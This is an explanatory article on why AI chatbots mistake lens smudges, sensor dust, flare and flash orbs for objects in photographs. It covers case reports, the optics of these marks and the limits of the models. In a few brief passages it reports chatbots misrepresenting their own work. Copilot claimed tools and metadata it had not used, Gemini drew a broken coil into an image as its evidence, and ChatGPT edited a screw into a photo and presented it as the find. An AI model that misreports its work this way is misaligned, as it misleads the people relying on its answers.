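# How AI chatbots mistake lens smudges and other camera artifacts for unusual objects

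## What is the error, and what cases are on record?

People use chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini to find out what a photograph shows. They often ask about a mark that nobody noticed when taking the photograph, such as a dark blob in a hallway or a pale disc over a roof. Dust, grease or water on the camera causes some of these marks. If a chatbot identifies a mark caused this way as an object in the scene, it is wrong, and the person asking has no easy way to tell.

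In an invented example, a woman photographs a harbour on a clear afternoon and later notices a soft grey patch in the sky above the masts. She uploads the picture to a chatbot and asks, "What is this object?" The chatbot answers that it is a weather balloon at high altitude, because the outline is round, there are no wings, and distance explains the blurred edge. The patch is actually the shadow of a speck of dust on the glass in front of the camera's image sensor.

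The answer correctly describes a round patch with a soft edge. Its only error is identifying the patch as an object in the sky.

### The error, its opposite and two relatives

A photographic artifact is a feature of a photograph that comes from the camera, its optics or its processing, not from the scene. The artifacts most relevant here come from two sorts of dirt. Lens dirt is smudges, dust, water or mud on the lens or on a window in front of it. Sensor dust is particles on the glass just in front of the image sensor, which cast small shadows on it. Chatbots read photographs with a vision-language model, an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. The lens-dirt error occurs when a vision-language model attributes a mark left by either sort of dirt to an object in the scene.

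The opposite error is to dismiss a real object as dirt. A distant bird or drone can also appear as a small grey patch, which a chatbot may wrongly attribute to a dusty sensor. The two errors have to be considered together, because a model that answered "dust" to every grey patch would never mistake dirt for an object but would still be useless.

People can also make the opposite error, mistaking a real object for a camera artifact. Metabunk is a forum whose members investigate UFO pictures and similar claims. In its thread *Unidentified object in Danish photo of birds (bird poop)*, one member thought a blurred blob was more likely to be dust on the sensor. Another expected sensor dust to look almost opaque, but this blob looked partly transparent. A third pointed out that the birds were in varying degrees of focus and that the farther ones were about as blurred as the blob, which put it among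 them. The thread's title gives the answer as bird droppings.

Two other mistakes are easily confused with the lens-dirt error. In misidentification, the chatbot gives the wrong name to a real object in front of the camera. In invention, it describes something where the photograph shows no mark. Researchers use the word "hallucination" for any statement a model makes about an image that the image does not support, which includes both invention and the lens-dirt error. A user can catch an invention by looking at the spot and finding nothing. But with lens dirt, the user finds a round grey patch there, just as the answer described, so the check seems to confirm the mistake.

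### From photograph to words

A vision-language model receives a grid of coloured pixels and a question, and turns them into an answer in four steps. OpenAI and Google publish little about how their current models work, so the steps below follow the common design of openly published models. Commercial systems may differ in detail.

First, software resizes the photograph and cuts it into small square patches. In one widely used open design, the resized image is 336 pixels on a side and each patch is 14, giving a 24-by-24 grid of 576 patches. If a phone photograph is 4,000 pixels wide, a mark 60 pixels across shrinks to about 5 pixels, smaller than a single patch. Newer models keep more detail by using larger images or several tiles of the same image.

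Next, a neural network called the encoder turns each patch into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Each vector also includes information from the other patches, so the vector for a grey smudge reflects the blue around it and the masts below. The encoder receives the pixels of a dust shadow in the same way as those of a balloon, and no number in the vector indicates that a mark came from the lens unless training happened to make that distinction useful.

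A third component converts these vectors into the format that the language model, the part of the system that writes text, uses for words. The language model then processes one long sequence, in which several hundred vectors represent the picture and a handful represent the user's question.

Finally, the language model generates the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, the system picks one, and the calculation repeats with that token added to the sequence. In the answer about the harbour picture, everything after the word "balloon" is therefore a continuation of a text about a balloon. The remark about the missing wings reads like the evidence that led to the name, but it was generated after the name and may not reflect how the model arrived at it.

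All of these components get their behaviour from training. Developers train the system on large collections of images paired with text, much of it captions from the web, and adjust its numbers until it predicts the text well from the image. Captions name what the photographer wanted to show. Someone who posts a harbour view writes about the harbour and hardly ever about the smudge in the corner, so examples that link such a smudge to the word "dust" are probably scarce, though this is an inference from what captions are for. In a later stage, people choose the better of two answers, and developers adjust the model to produce more answers like the chosen ones. If those people tend to prefer a definite, helpful-sounding answer to "the picture does not settle this", the model will give more answers of that definite kind. Whether this happens with marks on photographs is also a matter of inference.

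### The search for a real case

No verified case of the lens-dirt error has come to light. Verifying one would require the original photograph, the full exchange with the chatbot, and someone who established that dirt made the mark. A search of Metabunk, user forums for security cameras, and fact-checkers' reports on chatbots found several related cases but no instance of this error. The search did not cover ghost-hunting forums, which could well contain one. The lack of recorded cases is weak evidence about how often the error happens, because people who believe the chatbot's answer have no reason to post it as a mistake.

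The case closest in physical cause to a lens smudge is a photograph from Cornwall, which appears in the Metabunk thread *"UFOs" Cornwall July 12th 2025 (reflections of garden lights)*. It showed odd lights in an evening sky, and the poster wrote that ChatGPT had suggested taking the picture to Metabunk. Members traced the lights to a camera artifact, garden lamps reflected inside the lens; when they rotated the image, the two sets of lights matched. The poster had also misremembered the time of the photograph. The scene was much darker than at sunset, so the poster had misjudged how bright the lights in the sky were. The case is weak evidence against ChatGPT, because sending someone with a puzzling photograph to a forum of experienced investigators is good advice, and the referral by itself does not show that ChatGPT took the lights for objects.

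In one case, security camera software mistook a spider on the lens for a person in the scene. In a forum thread titled *Bloody Spiders!!!!*, a camera owner complained of "person" alerts whenever a spider sat on the lens, even when it filled 70% of the picture. The owner had set the software to ignore detections with a confidence below 85% but still got the alerts, so a blurred shape on the glass can receive a high confidence score. The software was YOLOv5, an object detector, which finds things in an image and gives each one a label from a fixed list and a confidence score. It is not a vision-language model and can't answer questions. It can only output a label from its list or nothing, whereas a chatbot could write "there is a spider on your lens". The thread doesn't establish whether a chatbot would do better.

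Camera owners also make this mistake without software. A Wyze camera user posted a dark blur under the heading *Very weird object I picked up this evening*. Others at once took it for an insect crawling over the lens, too close to be in focus, but the user replied that nothing about it looked like a bug. In the thread *Could someone t* on a forum for Eufy cameras, a user asked what a mark was and said it was not dirt or dust. The first person to answer said it was dust drifting close to the camera, lit by the infrared lamp beside the lens. No chatbot took part in either conversation, but they show how such questions reach a chatbot in practice. The person asking has often already ruled out the right answer, and the wording of a question can influence a model's answer.

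### Gemini and the empty living room

Some home cameras now routinely send their footage through a vision-language model. Google announced in *Your smart home is getting smarter, with help from Gemini* that its Gemini models would describe clips from its Nest cameras, so that an alert could read "the dog is digging in the garden" instead of "animal detected". In October 2025 it launched Home Brief, a daily summary based on these descriptions. Android Authority's *People think Google Home's latest feature* (2025) collects the first complaints from Reddit. One user received an account of somebody walking into the living room, sitting on a recliner and coming back later in the evening. The user said nobody had been home for the whole 24 hours.

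In a case closer to the subject, another user complained that cameras inside the house had reported a car driving past at night with its lights on as a person moving in the room. The model probably mistook the sweep of the headlights over the walls for a person. Headlights are part of the scene, unlike dirt on a lens, but the model would have made the same error as in the harbour picture, identifying a patch of brightness as an object.

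The summaries are generated without a prompt from the user, so no question could have misled the model in either case. However, the true cause is known only from the users' own accounts, and nobody else examined the footage. Several users in the same discussion found their summaries accurate, and one said they even identified the make and model of passing cars correctly. A complaint also doesn't always mean that the model made an error. In a later article on Gemini's camera descriptions, Android Authority accepted an Australian user's complaint about misidentified animals but saw little wrong with another label the user objected to, "truck" for what Australians call a ute.

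### A hidden camera that was a mouse receiver

In the best-known recent story of this kind, from February 2026, ChatGPT simply mistook the USB receiver of a wireless mouse for a hidden camera. The Ukrainian news outlet 24 Канал took the story from a post by Olena Tytarenko on the social network Threads. She had switched on her robot vacuum cleaner and gone out with the dog, and when she returned she found an unfamiliar little device with a USB-C plug on the floor. She asked ChatGPT what it was. The answer frightened her, especially because the cover on the inside of the door's peephole was open and she could not remember opening it. She thought of calling the police, but then she looked up the marking on the device and learned that it was a mouse receiver.

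The true cause is about as well established as an anecdote allows, since the owner had the object in her hand and a marking to search for. The article refers to AI misreading "images or descriptions of objects" but doesn't specify whether she uploaded a photograph or typed a description. Either way, there was a real object on the floor and no camera artifact. The story resembles the lens-dirt error in that something dull was mistaken for something alarming, and a frightened person easily found supporting evidence (the peephole) once the object had been given a name. Unlike someone with a grey patch in a sky photograph, she could check the answer by examining the object and looking up its marking.

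### The broken coil and other inventions

TechRadar's *‘I don't understand how this happens’* describes a Reddit user who uploaded a picture of the inside of a broken clothes dryer to Gemini and asked what was wrong. Gemini answered that the heating element had a break. The user could not see one and asked for an arrow pointing to it. Gemini returned the picture with an arrow pointing to a broken coil that was not in the original.

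Gemini's first answer is the part that resembles the lens-dirt error, because a vision-language model described a photograph and confidently named something in it. Its second answer was a generated image. As commenters on Reddit explained, the system responds to a request for an arrow by redrawing the whole picture, and it is likely to draw a broken coil if the conversation has mentioned one. The new picture was therefore no evidence for the first answer, although it looked like strong evidence. This account rests on a single Reddit thread, and TechRadar does not give the dryer's real fault. The heating element may have had a break out of sight, in which case Gemini's diagnosis was right by luck, since the photograph did not support it.

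Qubit's *A ChatGPT öt perc alatt megtalált egy elveszett fülhallgatót a kavicsok között* (2026), in Hungarian, describes a similar case alongside a success. A father lost a small white earbud among pale pebbles at dusk, gave up looking after ten minutes, and uploaded photographs of the ground to ChatGPT. It asked for shots from directly above and gave the place to search as percentages of the picture's width and height. By his account, he had the earbud within five minutes. A commenter on his post added that ChatGPT can now open an uploaded image in a cloud workspace, zoom in, go through it piece by piece and apply filters. Another user reported trying the same with a lost screw, but said ChatGPT edited a screw into the photograph and presented that as the result.

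The earbud was small, faint and pale against a cluttered pale background, and the chatbot still found it. Current systems can therefore detect small details, at least when they examine a picture in pieces, so their errors with dust marks are not simply due to missing small details. But finding a known object is a different task from explaining an unknown mark. The father told ChatGPT what to look for, and he could check the spot himself.

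*ChatGPT and Gemini are 'restoring' blank images into creepy, unsettling nightmare-fuel* (Gangwar, 2026) describes what happens when users ask chatbots to restore an old photograph but don't supply one. ChatGPT produced a complete scene from a blank white image, and Gemini did so with no attachment at all. The fault in these cases lies in image generation, since there is no mark to misread. Editing tools can both misread a mark and invent content. *Does Adobe Dream of the Moon?* (Mitchell) recounts how Adobe's removal tool replaced the shadow of sensor dust with a moon-like disc, and PetaPixel's *Adobe Lightroom Adds Bizarre ‘UFO’ Into Photographer’s Photo* (2025) reports that the tool left a "UFO" in a photograph of the Moon.

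### Chatbots as judges of UFO photographs

One would most expect the error with UFO photographs, and people do show these to chatbots. In September 2025, Franco (2025), in *AI Analysis of UFO Photos*, a newsletter on physics problems, gave ChatGPT 5 several pictures by Billy Meier, a Swiss man famous for claiming contact with extraterrestrials, and asked whether the craft in them were small models or something much larger. ChatGPT leaned towards a fake when shown whole photographs. Franco then cropped them so that nothing showed the subject was a UFO, and ChatGPT's conclusions were very different. He infers that ChatGPT is biased towards calling a photograph fake once it recognises a UFO picture.

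That may be so, but cropping also removes useful evidence, such as the surroundings that give a sense of scale. Franco writes that he took care to leave enough information in each crop, but nobody has checked this independently, and there is no agreed true size of the craft against which to judge either answer. Still, the same pixels got different answers depending on what surrounded them. The famous picture got the more sceptical answer, so a chatbot may not always favour the exotic explanation. With a grey dot in a picture of a well-known UFO type, the opposite error might be more likely.

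In *Geolocating with GPT4*, a 2023 Metabunk thread, Mick West gave GPT-4 a written account of an airline passenger who had photographed a blinding light in the Nevada desert. The experiment is sometimes taken for a case of this error, but it isn't one, because GPT-4 received no image. GPT-4 first responded with a general caution about UFO claims. It named the Crescent Dunes plant, the explanation West was looking for, only after he asked for a solar power facility that might explain the sighting.

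Another example involves a drawn figure, the Ebbinghaus illusion, in which two equal circles look unequal because of the circles around them. TechRadar's *If ChatGPT can be fooled by this simple optical illusion* describes an altered version from Reddit in which one circle is plainly smaller to a human eye. ChatGPT said the two were the same size. TechRadar attributes the error to a search for similar images online. Whatever the cause, the answer fitted the standard illusion better than the altered image.

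### What the anecdotes cannot show

These stories don't show how often the error happens. People post the exchanges that frightened or amused them and rarely post the ones in which a chatbot correctly suggested wiping the lens, so we don't know how many conversations the published mistakes came from.

Professional fact-checkers are more systematic, though their subject is different. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, logged 39 major errors in the first five months of a trial in which it asked chatbots about false claims circulating online. For instance, most of the chatbots accepted an AI-generated picture of an aircraft cabin window as real. The count doesn't give an error rate, and it concerns where pictures come from rather than marks on them. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, said in Factnameh's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation* that errors are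 normal for such models, especially with blurred, cropped or low-context images. His remark fits a dust mark in an empty sky, which is blurred and has little context, but it is an expert's opinion about war footage.

In the summer of 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism measured how often chatbots succeed at a related task, identifying the origin of photographs. It gave seven models ten press photographs and asked for the location, date and source of each, according to *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* in the *Columbia Journalism Review*. Of 280 queries, 14 (5%) produced a fully correct answer. The best model, the newest ChatGPT at the time, answered just over a quarter of its queries fully correctly. For a picture of an earthquake in Myanmar, Microsoft's Copilot listed the tools it had supposedly used and the metadata it had supposedly extracted, and concluded that one John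 Smith had taken the photograph in Moscow. The uploaded screenshot contained no such metadata.

The 5% figure should not be applied to lens dirt, because naming the photographer of a news picture is hard in a way that recognising a smudge is not, and all the models in that test have since had successors. A smaller finding from the same test is more relevant to the anecdotes. A chatbot sometimes labelled a downloaded photograph as AI-generated and a screenshot of the same photograph as real, or the other way round. A single exchange on Reddit therefore shows only that a chatbot can give a certain answer. It takes repeated trials to find out whether the chatbot would give that answer again to the same picture, or to the same smudge in another picture.

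## What marks does dirt leave in a photograph, and why can they pass for objects?

Dirt on a camera rarely looks like dirt in the photograph, because a lens focused on a harbour or a hallway cannot also focus on something a few millimetres from its own glass. The blur can turn a jagged grain of sand on the window in front of the lens into a smooth round disc, and a greasy thumbprint into a pale haze with no recognisable print. Two optical models predict fairly exactly what this blur looks like.

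### Lost light and stray light

Gu, Ramamoorthi and colleagues (2009), in *Removing Image Artifacts Due to Dirty Camera Lenses and Thin Occluders*, describe the brightness of each pixel behind a dirty lens with one formula:

I = I₀·a + c·b

Here I is the brightness the camera records at a given pixel, and I₀ is the brightness it would have recorded through a clean lens. The attenuation, a, is the fraction of the scene's light that gets past the dirt, from 0 where the dirt is opaque to 1 where the glass is clean. The scattering term, b, measures how strongly the dirt redirects stray light towards that pixel. Both a and b vary across the picture, but they depend on the dirty camera, so they stay the same from one photograph to the next until someone cleans the lens. The total light falling on the lens from all directions is c, which has one value for the whole photograph (strictly, one each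 for red, green and blue) and changes with the surroundings.

In an invented example, a is 0.9 and c·b is 0.05, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. A bright sky of 0.8 becomes 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.77, so the smudge looks slightly darker than the sky around it. A shaded wall of 0.1 becomes 0.14, so the same smudge looks brighter than the wall. If the sun then strikes the lens and c·b rises to 0.15, the smudged patch of sky becomes 0.87, which is brighter than the surrounding sky. This can happen even when the sun is outside the picture, because a lens collects light from a wider field than the sensor records.

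Gu and colleagues checked the formula by projecting a shifting checkerboard onto a scene and photographing it through a dirty lens. The black squares sent out no light, so any brightness there had to come from scattering. The sum of the two components matched an ordinary picture of the scene under white light with an average error of 0.6%.

The marks are soft because each pixel receives its light through a whole patch of the dirty surface. The values of a and b are averages over that patch, and neighbouring pixels use nearly the same patch, so the averages change only gradually across the picture. Scene detail often shows through because the dirt multiplies the scene's brightness by a number and does not replace it. Suppose a dark rope of brightness 0.2 crosses a sky of 0.8 behind the first smudge. The two values become 0.23 and 0.77, so the rope loses a tenth of its contrast but its edge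 stays just as sharp, whereas a real balloon would have hidden the rope.

That is a good sign to look for, but it works only when there is detail behind the mark. The patch in the harbour picture had only clear sky behind it, so there was no detail to show through or disappear. The sign also fails with thick mud, for which a can fall to 0, and the formula works less well when a strong light such as the sun shines into the lens.

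### Why a speck becomes a disc

The size and darkness of a mark depend on where the dirt sits and how wide the lens is open. Willson, Maimone and colleagues (2005) at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory worked this out for the Mars rovers' cameras in *An Optical Model for Image Artifacts Produced by Dust Particles on Lenses*. Each pixel collects a cone of light that spreads from one point in the scene. At the lens, the cone is as wide as the entrance pupil, which is the lens opening as seen from the front. A dust particle inside the cone darkens the pixel by the fraction of the light it blocks.

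The mark consists of all the pixels whose cones include the particle. If the particle is much smaller than the pupil, these pixels form a patch shaped like the pupil, usually a circle, whatever the particle's own shape. If the particle has width d and the cone has width P where it crosses the dirty surface, the patch is darkened by a fraction (d/P)², the ratio of their circular areas. The patch on the sensor is Pv/w wide, where v is the distance from the lens to the sensor and w is the distance from the dirty surface to the pupil. The particle's size has almost no effect on this width.

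Willson and colleagues tested the model with a 24 mm lens behind a window 22 mm from the pupil. They scattered particles about 0.25, 0.5 and 1 mm wide over the window and photographed a white target 800 mm away at three apertures. An aperture's f-number is the focal length divided by the width of the opening, so at f/11 this lens has an opening of 24/11, or 2.2 mm. The cone of light is slightly narrower at the window, 2.12 mm, so a particle 0.25 mm wide blocks (0.25/2.12)², or 1.4%, of the light. At f/22 the cone is half as wide and the same particle blocks 5.6%.

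| Aperture | Cone width at the window | Darkening by a 0.25 mm particle (from the formula) | Modelled width of the mark | Measured width of the marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f/11 | 2.12 mm | 1.4% | 195 pixels | 191–203 pixels |
| f/16 | 1.46 mm | 2.9% | 134 pixels | 133–135 pixels |
| f/22 | 1.06 mm | 5.6% | 98 pixels | 90–102 pixels |

All three modelled widths fall within the measured ranges. The evidence on darkness is weaker because the test particles varied too much in size to compare predicted and measured darkness, so the percentages come from geometry alone. The photographs did show marks of about the same size but three levels of darkness, as the model predicts for three sizes of particle.

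Closing the aperture from f/11 to f/22 halves the width of the disc and makes it four times as dark. A spot that stands out in one photograph may be almost invisible in the next, even though the dust has not moved. Many such marks are faint. When Willson and colleagues printed a picture from a helicopter test with dust on the lens, they stretched its contrast so that readers could see the spots better. Someone who brightens or sharpens a photograph to examine a strange mark may unintentionally make dust spots more visible too.

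This geometry largely explains why a speck can pass for an object. The mark has a regular outline, because the lens opening is regular, and a fairly even tone inside, so it looks nothing like a grain or a fibre. Its edge fades out over a band about as wide as the particle's own projection, roughly 23 pixels in the example. A distant balloon seen through haze would also look like an evenly grey disc with a slightly blurred edge.

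Once a particle is wider than the cone, its mark takes the particle's own shape and is completely dark except at the edges. An insect on the outer window of a security camera can be this wide, so it may keep a recognisable outline with legs and a body. The spider that set off the "person" alerts probably left a mark of this kind.

Dust within the range of the disc model has also appeared on Mars. In 2005, after the rover Opportunity drove out of a sand dune, one of its front cameras showed a dark spot about 17 pixels across against the sky. Willson and colleagues traced the spot to a particle about 0.09 mm wide on the camera's window, 25 mm from the pupil.

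Dust can also leave a bright spot if the sun shines on the window and a particle scatters sunlight into the cone. Willson and colleagues left bright spots out of their calculations, reasoning that dust blocks light far more easily than it scatters light in exactly the right direction.

### Haze and streaks on phones

The width formula has the distance w in its denominator, so dirt close to the pupil leaves a very wide mark. If the window in the example were 2 mm from the pupil instead of 22 mm, the disc at f/11 would grow from 195 pixels to about 2,200, while the darkening would stay near 1.3%. Nobody would notice such a faint change over such a large area. A particle at the pupil itself darkens the entire picture evenly.

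Many phones come close to this case because their lenses are only a few millimetres deep and the glass that people touch is directly in front of them. A fingerprint on that glass covers most or all of the pupil, so every pixel receives its light through much the same grease. In Gu and colleagues' formula, a and b are then each nearly constant across the image. If a is 0.9 and c·b is 0.1, white stays at 1 but black rises to 0.1, and the picture looks hazy. Grease also spreads light from lamps and the sun into the area around them, adding streaks or a glow.

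Choi, Park and Kim (2025), in *SIDL*, photographed 300 scenes with an iPhone 12 Pro through dirty plastic films in a holder close to the lens. They made fingerprints with hand cream, sprayed on water droplets, cut scratches with a knife, and trapped sand and tiny threads between two films. The fingerprints blurred the whole picture, as the geometry predicts. Scratches scattered light sharply in several directions, and water scattered it in circles. The sand and threads produced darker regions. This does not contradict the model, because sand grains and threads can block a good part of a phone's small pupil, and a film in a holder is slightly farther away than dirt on the glass. A phone can therefore produce a dark patch as well as haze.

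In a second set of phone photographs, Park, Choi and colleagues varied the distance between the dirt and the lens. For *CLP*, they held a glass plate with mud, droplets or condensation at 0, 1, 3 and 5 cm from the lens of a Samsung Galaxy S20 Ultra, and found that identical dirt produced markedly different damage as the gap changed. But when they scored each picture by its pixel-by-pixel difference from a clean one, the position and extent of mud and droplets often mattered more than the gap. This score measures total damage, so it does not distinguish a general haze from a single well-defined blob, and only the blob is likely to pass for an object.

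A speck is therefore more likely to leave a definite spot in photographs from cameras with a separate outer window, such as security cameras, car cameras and cameras in protective housings. The same goes for a phone pointed through a dirty windscreen.

### Dust on the sensor

Dust behind the lens can also leave defined spots. The sensor often sits behind a thin filter, and dust settles on this filter when the owner changes lenses. *Removal of Image Artifacts from Sensor Dust* (Lin, Guo and Zhou, 2008), a Microsoft patent application, treats the dust as a partly transparent layer that casts a shadow on the sensor. The amount of blur in the shadow equals the gap between filter and sensor divided by the f-number.

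If dust sits 1 mm above pixels that are 0.005 mm wide, an invented but plausible example, the blur is about 9 pixels wide at f/22 and 50 pixels at f/4. Narrow apertures therefore give small, dark, fairly crisp spots, while wide apertures spread the same shadow so thinly that it may vanish. Cameras often use a narrow aperture in bright sunshine, and spots show up clearly against a blue sky, so photographers are likely to discover sensor dust on a clear afternoon. Lin and colleagues leave scattering out of their model because it is negligible, so for practical purposes sensor dust only darkens the image.

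At a wide aperture, the shadow of sensor dust can be pale and partly transparent, so the Metabunk member who expected it to look almost opaque was right only for narrow apertures.

The spots also stay in the same pattern until someone cleans the sensor surface, according to *Source camera identification based on sensor dust characteristics*. *Digital Single Lens Reflex Camera Identification from Traces of Sensor Dust* (2008) reports that investigators can use this pattern to match a photograph to the camera that took it, with few false matches. Both papers are about cameras with interchangeable lenses. Dust can't get into a phone's sealed camera as easily, though the camera can still contain some.

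A mark that stays in roughly the same place in the frame while the scene changes is a strong sign of dirt. Sensor-dust marks do shift when the focus setting changes, and Li, Zhou and Lin (2012) base their method on this shift in *Removal of dust artifacts in focal stack image sequences*.

### Flare and flash "orbs"

Lens flare appears when light from a bright source, such as a lamp or the sun, strays inside the lens and reaches the wrong part of the sensor. In *Toward Flare-Free Images*, Kotp and Torki (2023) distinguish streaks, which dirt and scratches produce, from ghosts, which come from reflections between the pieces of glass in the lens. Streaks radiate from the light source and stay attached to it when the camera moves. Ghosts are circles, ovals or polygons, often in a row, and they move in the opposite direction to the light. Clean lenses produce ghosts too, so wiping the glass does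 not necessarily remove them.

Dirt on a lens causes streaks predictably enough that they can be simulated. To create artificial flare, *How to Train Neural Networks for Flare Removal* (2020) adds about 30 random dots and 30 bent lines to a simulated lens opening, to represent dust and scratches, and computes how a lamp would look through it.

Phone cameras produce their own kind of ghost, a reflection that is particularly easy to mistake for a real object. Light from a lamp reflects twice inside the lens and comes to a focus again elsewhere on the sensor, forming a small, bright spot that is fairly sharp, whereas dirt leaves a soft mark. Dai, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Nighttime Smartphone Reflective Flare Removal Using Optical Center Symmetry Prior*, found that this spot lies directly opposite the lamp, at the same distance from the picture's optical centre. They took 20 photographs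 in dark scenes with each of three phones (a Huawei P40, an iPhone 13 Pro and a ZTE Axon 20 5G), and the positions fitted this rule on all three phones, within the error of marking an overexposed lamp by hand. The ghost is an upside-down copy of the lamp and can show its individual LEDs.

Anyone can apply the rule by rotating the picture 180 degrees and checking whether the lights line up with those in the original, as the Metabunk members did with the Cornwall garden lamps. The picture must be uncropped, because cropping usually moves its centre. Without such a check, the ghosts are hard to recognise. Dai and colleagues note that they can resemble distant streetlights, and that flare-removal software trained on an earlier collection of flare images tends to erase real streetlights and bright windows too.

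Flash "orbs" come from dust, pollen or droplets in the air, not on the camera. A particle a few centimetres from the lens receives far more light from the flash than the scene behind it. It is also far out of focus, so the camera records it as a pale, partly transparent circle. Compact cameras and phones are prone to this because the flash sits right beside the lens. Security cameras with infrared lamps produce the same circles at night, which was the explanation the Eufy user received. Unlike lens dirt, the particle drifts, so a second flash picture will show the orb somewhere else or not at all.

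| Mark | Look | Cause | What it resembles | Sign that gives it away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dust shadow | Small, round, dark spot with a soft edge, clearest in plain sky | Dust on the sensor's filter or on an outer window blocks light | Balloon, drone or distant bird | It keeps nearly the same place in other photographs and is darker at narrow apertures |
| Smudge | Haze or blur, with streaks near lamps; a broad patch if the dirty glass is farther away | Grease spreads light and scatters stray light into the camera | Mist, smoke or a ghostly figure | Scene detail continues through it, and it goes away after a wipe |
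| Droplet | Rounded blurred patch that distorts the scene, or a circular glow | Water on the glass bends and scatters light | Glowing ball or translucent disc | Distorted scene detail inside it; it runs or dries |
| Flare ghost | Bright spot, or a row of circles and polygons | Light reflects between surfaces inside the lens | Streetlight, or lights in the sky | A lamp lies opposite it across the centre, and it moves against the lamp |
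| Flash "orb" | Pale, partly transparent circle, sometimes with a trail | Flash or infrared light reflects off particles near the lens | Spirit or floating sphere | It needs a flash or infrared lamp and changes place between pictures |

The resemblances to streetlights, the Cornwall sky lights and spirits come from recorded observations or mistakes, while most of the others are judgements based on the shape and tone of the marks. Several of the signs can't be checked with only a single picture, and whether a vision-language model uses the remaining ones is a separate question.

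### How people have misread such marks

Ghost hunters have long presented flash orbs as spirits of the dead. Some enthusiasts similarly took "rods" for unknown animals. Rods are long flying shapes with a row of bulges along each side, made by insects that fly across the frame during the exposure. At a factory in the Chinese province of Jilin, surveillance cameras filmed rods flying into large nets that an investigator had put up to catch them. The nets contained moths and other ordinary insects.

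Cases from Mars are better documented, because NASA publishes the raw images with their times. In April 2021, many viewers mistook lens flare in a picture from the rover Perseverance for a rainbow, until NASA corrected them. In December 2022, a black shape seemed to hover in the sky of another Perseverance picture. According to CNET's *Sorry, This NASA Mars Rover Image Doesn't Show a Flying UFO* (2022), people on Reddit joked that it was an ant or a plastic bag, and the shape did look like a speck of dirt or flying debris. It was a fault in the camera's pixels, so a sceptic who blamed dirt on the lens would also have been wrong.

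In August 2023, the Curiosity rover photographed what looked like a dark jellyfish with tentacles over a rocky hill. ScienceAlert's *There's a Bizarre 'Jellyfish' in This Photo of Mars* attributes it to a charged particle from space that probably hit the camera's detector. The shape covered only about 15 pixels, according to EarthSky, so viewers imagined most of its detail. It was absent from pictures taken in the same direction less than two minutes earlier and had gone from the same camera's view 78 minutes later, whereas dirt would normally have stayed.

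The same reasoning showed that one suspected smudge of dirt was a real event. Seconds after Curiosity landed in August 2012, a small camera under its body photographed a smudge on the horizon, and space enthusiasts wondered whether it was dirt on the lens or a whirlwind of dust. *Photo mystery solved?* (2012) reports NASA's conclusion that the rover had photographed the aftermath of a crash. The rocket-powered stage that had lowered it to the ground had just come down in the distance, and pictures from about 45 minutes later showed no cloud.

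## Why do models miss the signs that a mark is on the lens?

A model can misjudge a dust mark because nothing in the photograph distinguishes dust from an object. Only another photograph or some knowledge of the camera can supply the missing information. A model can also fail when the photograph does contain a sign, such as a rope that stays visible through the mark, but the sign doesn't affect its answer. A better model could avoid this second kind of error.

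No published study appears to have traced how a vision-language model processes a lens smudge, from pixels to answer. Researchers have done such studies with dog breeds, overlapping circles and image noise, so the claims below about lens dirt are inferences from those results or from how the models work.

### What one photograph cannot settle

The position of a mark in a photograph gives the direction its light came from, but not the distance. An object of width S at a distance D leaves an image about Sv/D wide on the sensor, where v is again the distance from the lens to the sensor. A small speck leaves a disc Pv/w wide, so the two look equally large when S/D equals P/w. In the NASA dust test at f/11, P/w was 2.12/22, or about 0.096, so the speck's disc was about as wide as the image of a 1-metre balloon 10 metres away, or a 10-metre balloon 100 metres away.

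A single photo also can't show whether a mark is attached to the camera. The woman at the harbour has no second picture to compare, so she can't check whether the patch stays in the same part of the frame.

The best possible answer to her question is therefore a probability. If a dust shadow and a hazy balloon would look equally like the patch, only the relative frequency of dust and balloons can make one more likely than the other. Suppose that 90 of every 100 such patches are dust (an invented figure, since nobody seems to have counted). "Probably dust" would then be the right answer, though it would be wrong one time in ten. Without more evidence, a model can't be expected to know what the patch is, but it shouldn't state flatly that it is a weather balloon.

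In a test on film footage, models usually guessed how the camera had processed the image instead of saying they couldn't tell. *MediaStormBench-CameraLog* (Mai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 models three frames from each of 330 clips and asked which formula the camera had used to compress brightness into pixel values. The best model was right 20% of the time, while always naming the most common formula would have scored 16%. The researchers then removed the correct formula from the options, which made "cannot be determined" the right answer. The models almost never chose it and usually switched to another formula, often one from the same camera brand.

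The models struggled partly because they lacked evidence, since a change of exposure can look much like a change of formula. When Mai and colleagues supplied the manufacturers' specifications, strong models reached 82% on pictures of calibrated test charts, which contain known shades, but the specifications hardly helped with natural scenes. Lens dirt is a different problem, but with a patch in an empty sky, models also have nothing to compare it with.

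A second image can supply the comparison. *SenseBench* (2026) tests whether models can name faults in satellite images, either from one image or from a pair. One open model, Qwen3VL-32B, scored 0.638 with single images and 0.730 with pairs. Its score for clouds, which hide part of the ground, rose from 0.588 to 0.803. For blur, which it already recognised fairly well from single images, the score rose only from 0.718 to 0.727. Comparison makes it easier to identify something that covers part of the scene, so it would probably help with dust spots too, though the benchmark did not include them.

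### What shrinking the picture removes

Even when a photograph contains a usable sign that a mark is on the lens, the software may remove that sign by shrinking the image before the model receives it. If a phone picture 4,000 pixels wide is reduced to 336, each new pixel is the average of about 12 by 12 original ones. A disc 195 pixels wide, like the one in the NASA test, shrinks to 16 pixels but stays about as dark. Averaging also reduces random noise, so a broad, faint mark may remain quite visible.

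Shrinking a photo can leave the mark visible while removing the signs that it is dirt. One sign is the mark's soft edge, which was about 23 pixels wide in the original but is only 2 pixels wide after shrinking, hardly softer than the edge of a mast. Another is thin detail that shows through the mark. A rope 6 pixels wide shrinks to half a pixel and blends into the sky, so the model can no longer use it to tell a transparent smudge from a solid object.

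This calculation applies to one design and doesn't measure how often any model makes mistakes. Newer models lose less detail, and a user can upload a close crop, which keeps the mark's soft edge but removes much of the surrounding scene.

### What the encoder keeps

Many vision-language models use an encoder such as OpenAI's CLIP, which learned by matching pictures with their captions. In this training, a picture's features are useful if they help identify the right caption. Captions seldom mention a dirty lens, so the encoder may learn to produce nearly the same vectors for pictures of the same harbour taken through a clean lens and a greasy one. The evidence of grease would then be lost in the encoder. This explanation is a conjecture, with mixed support from experiments on other details that captions rarely mention.

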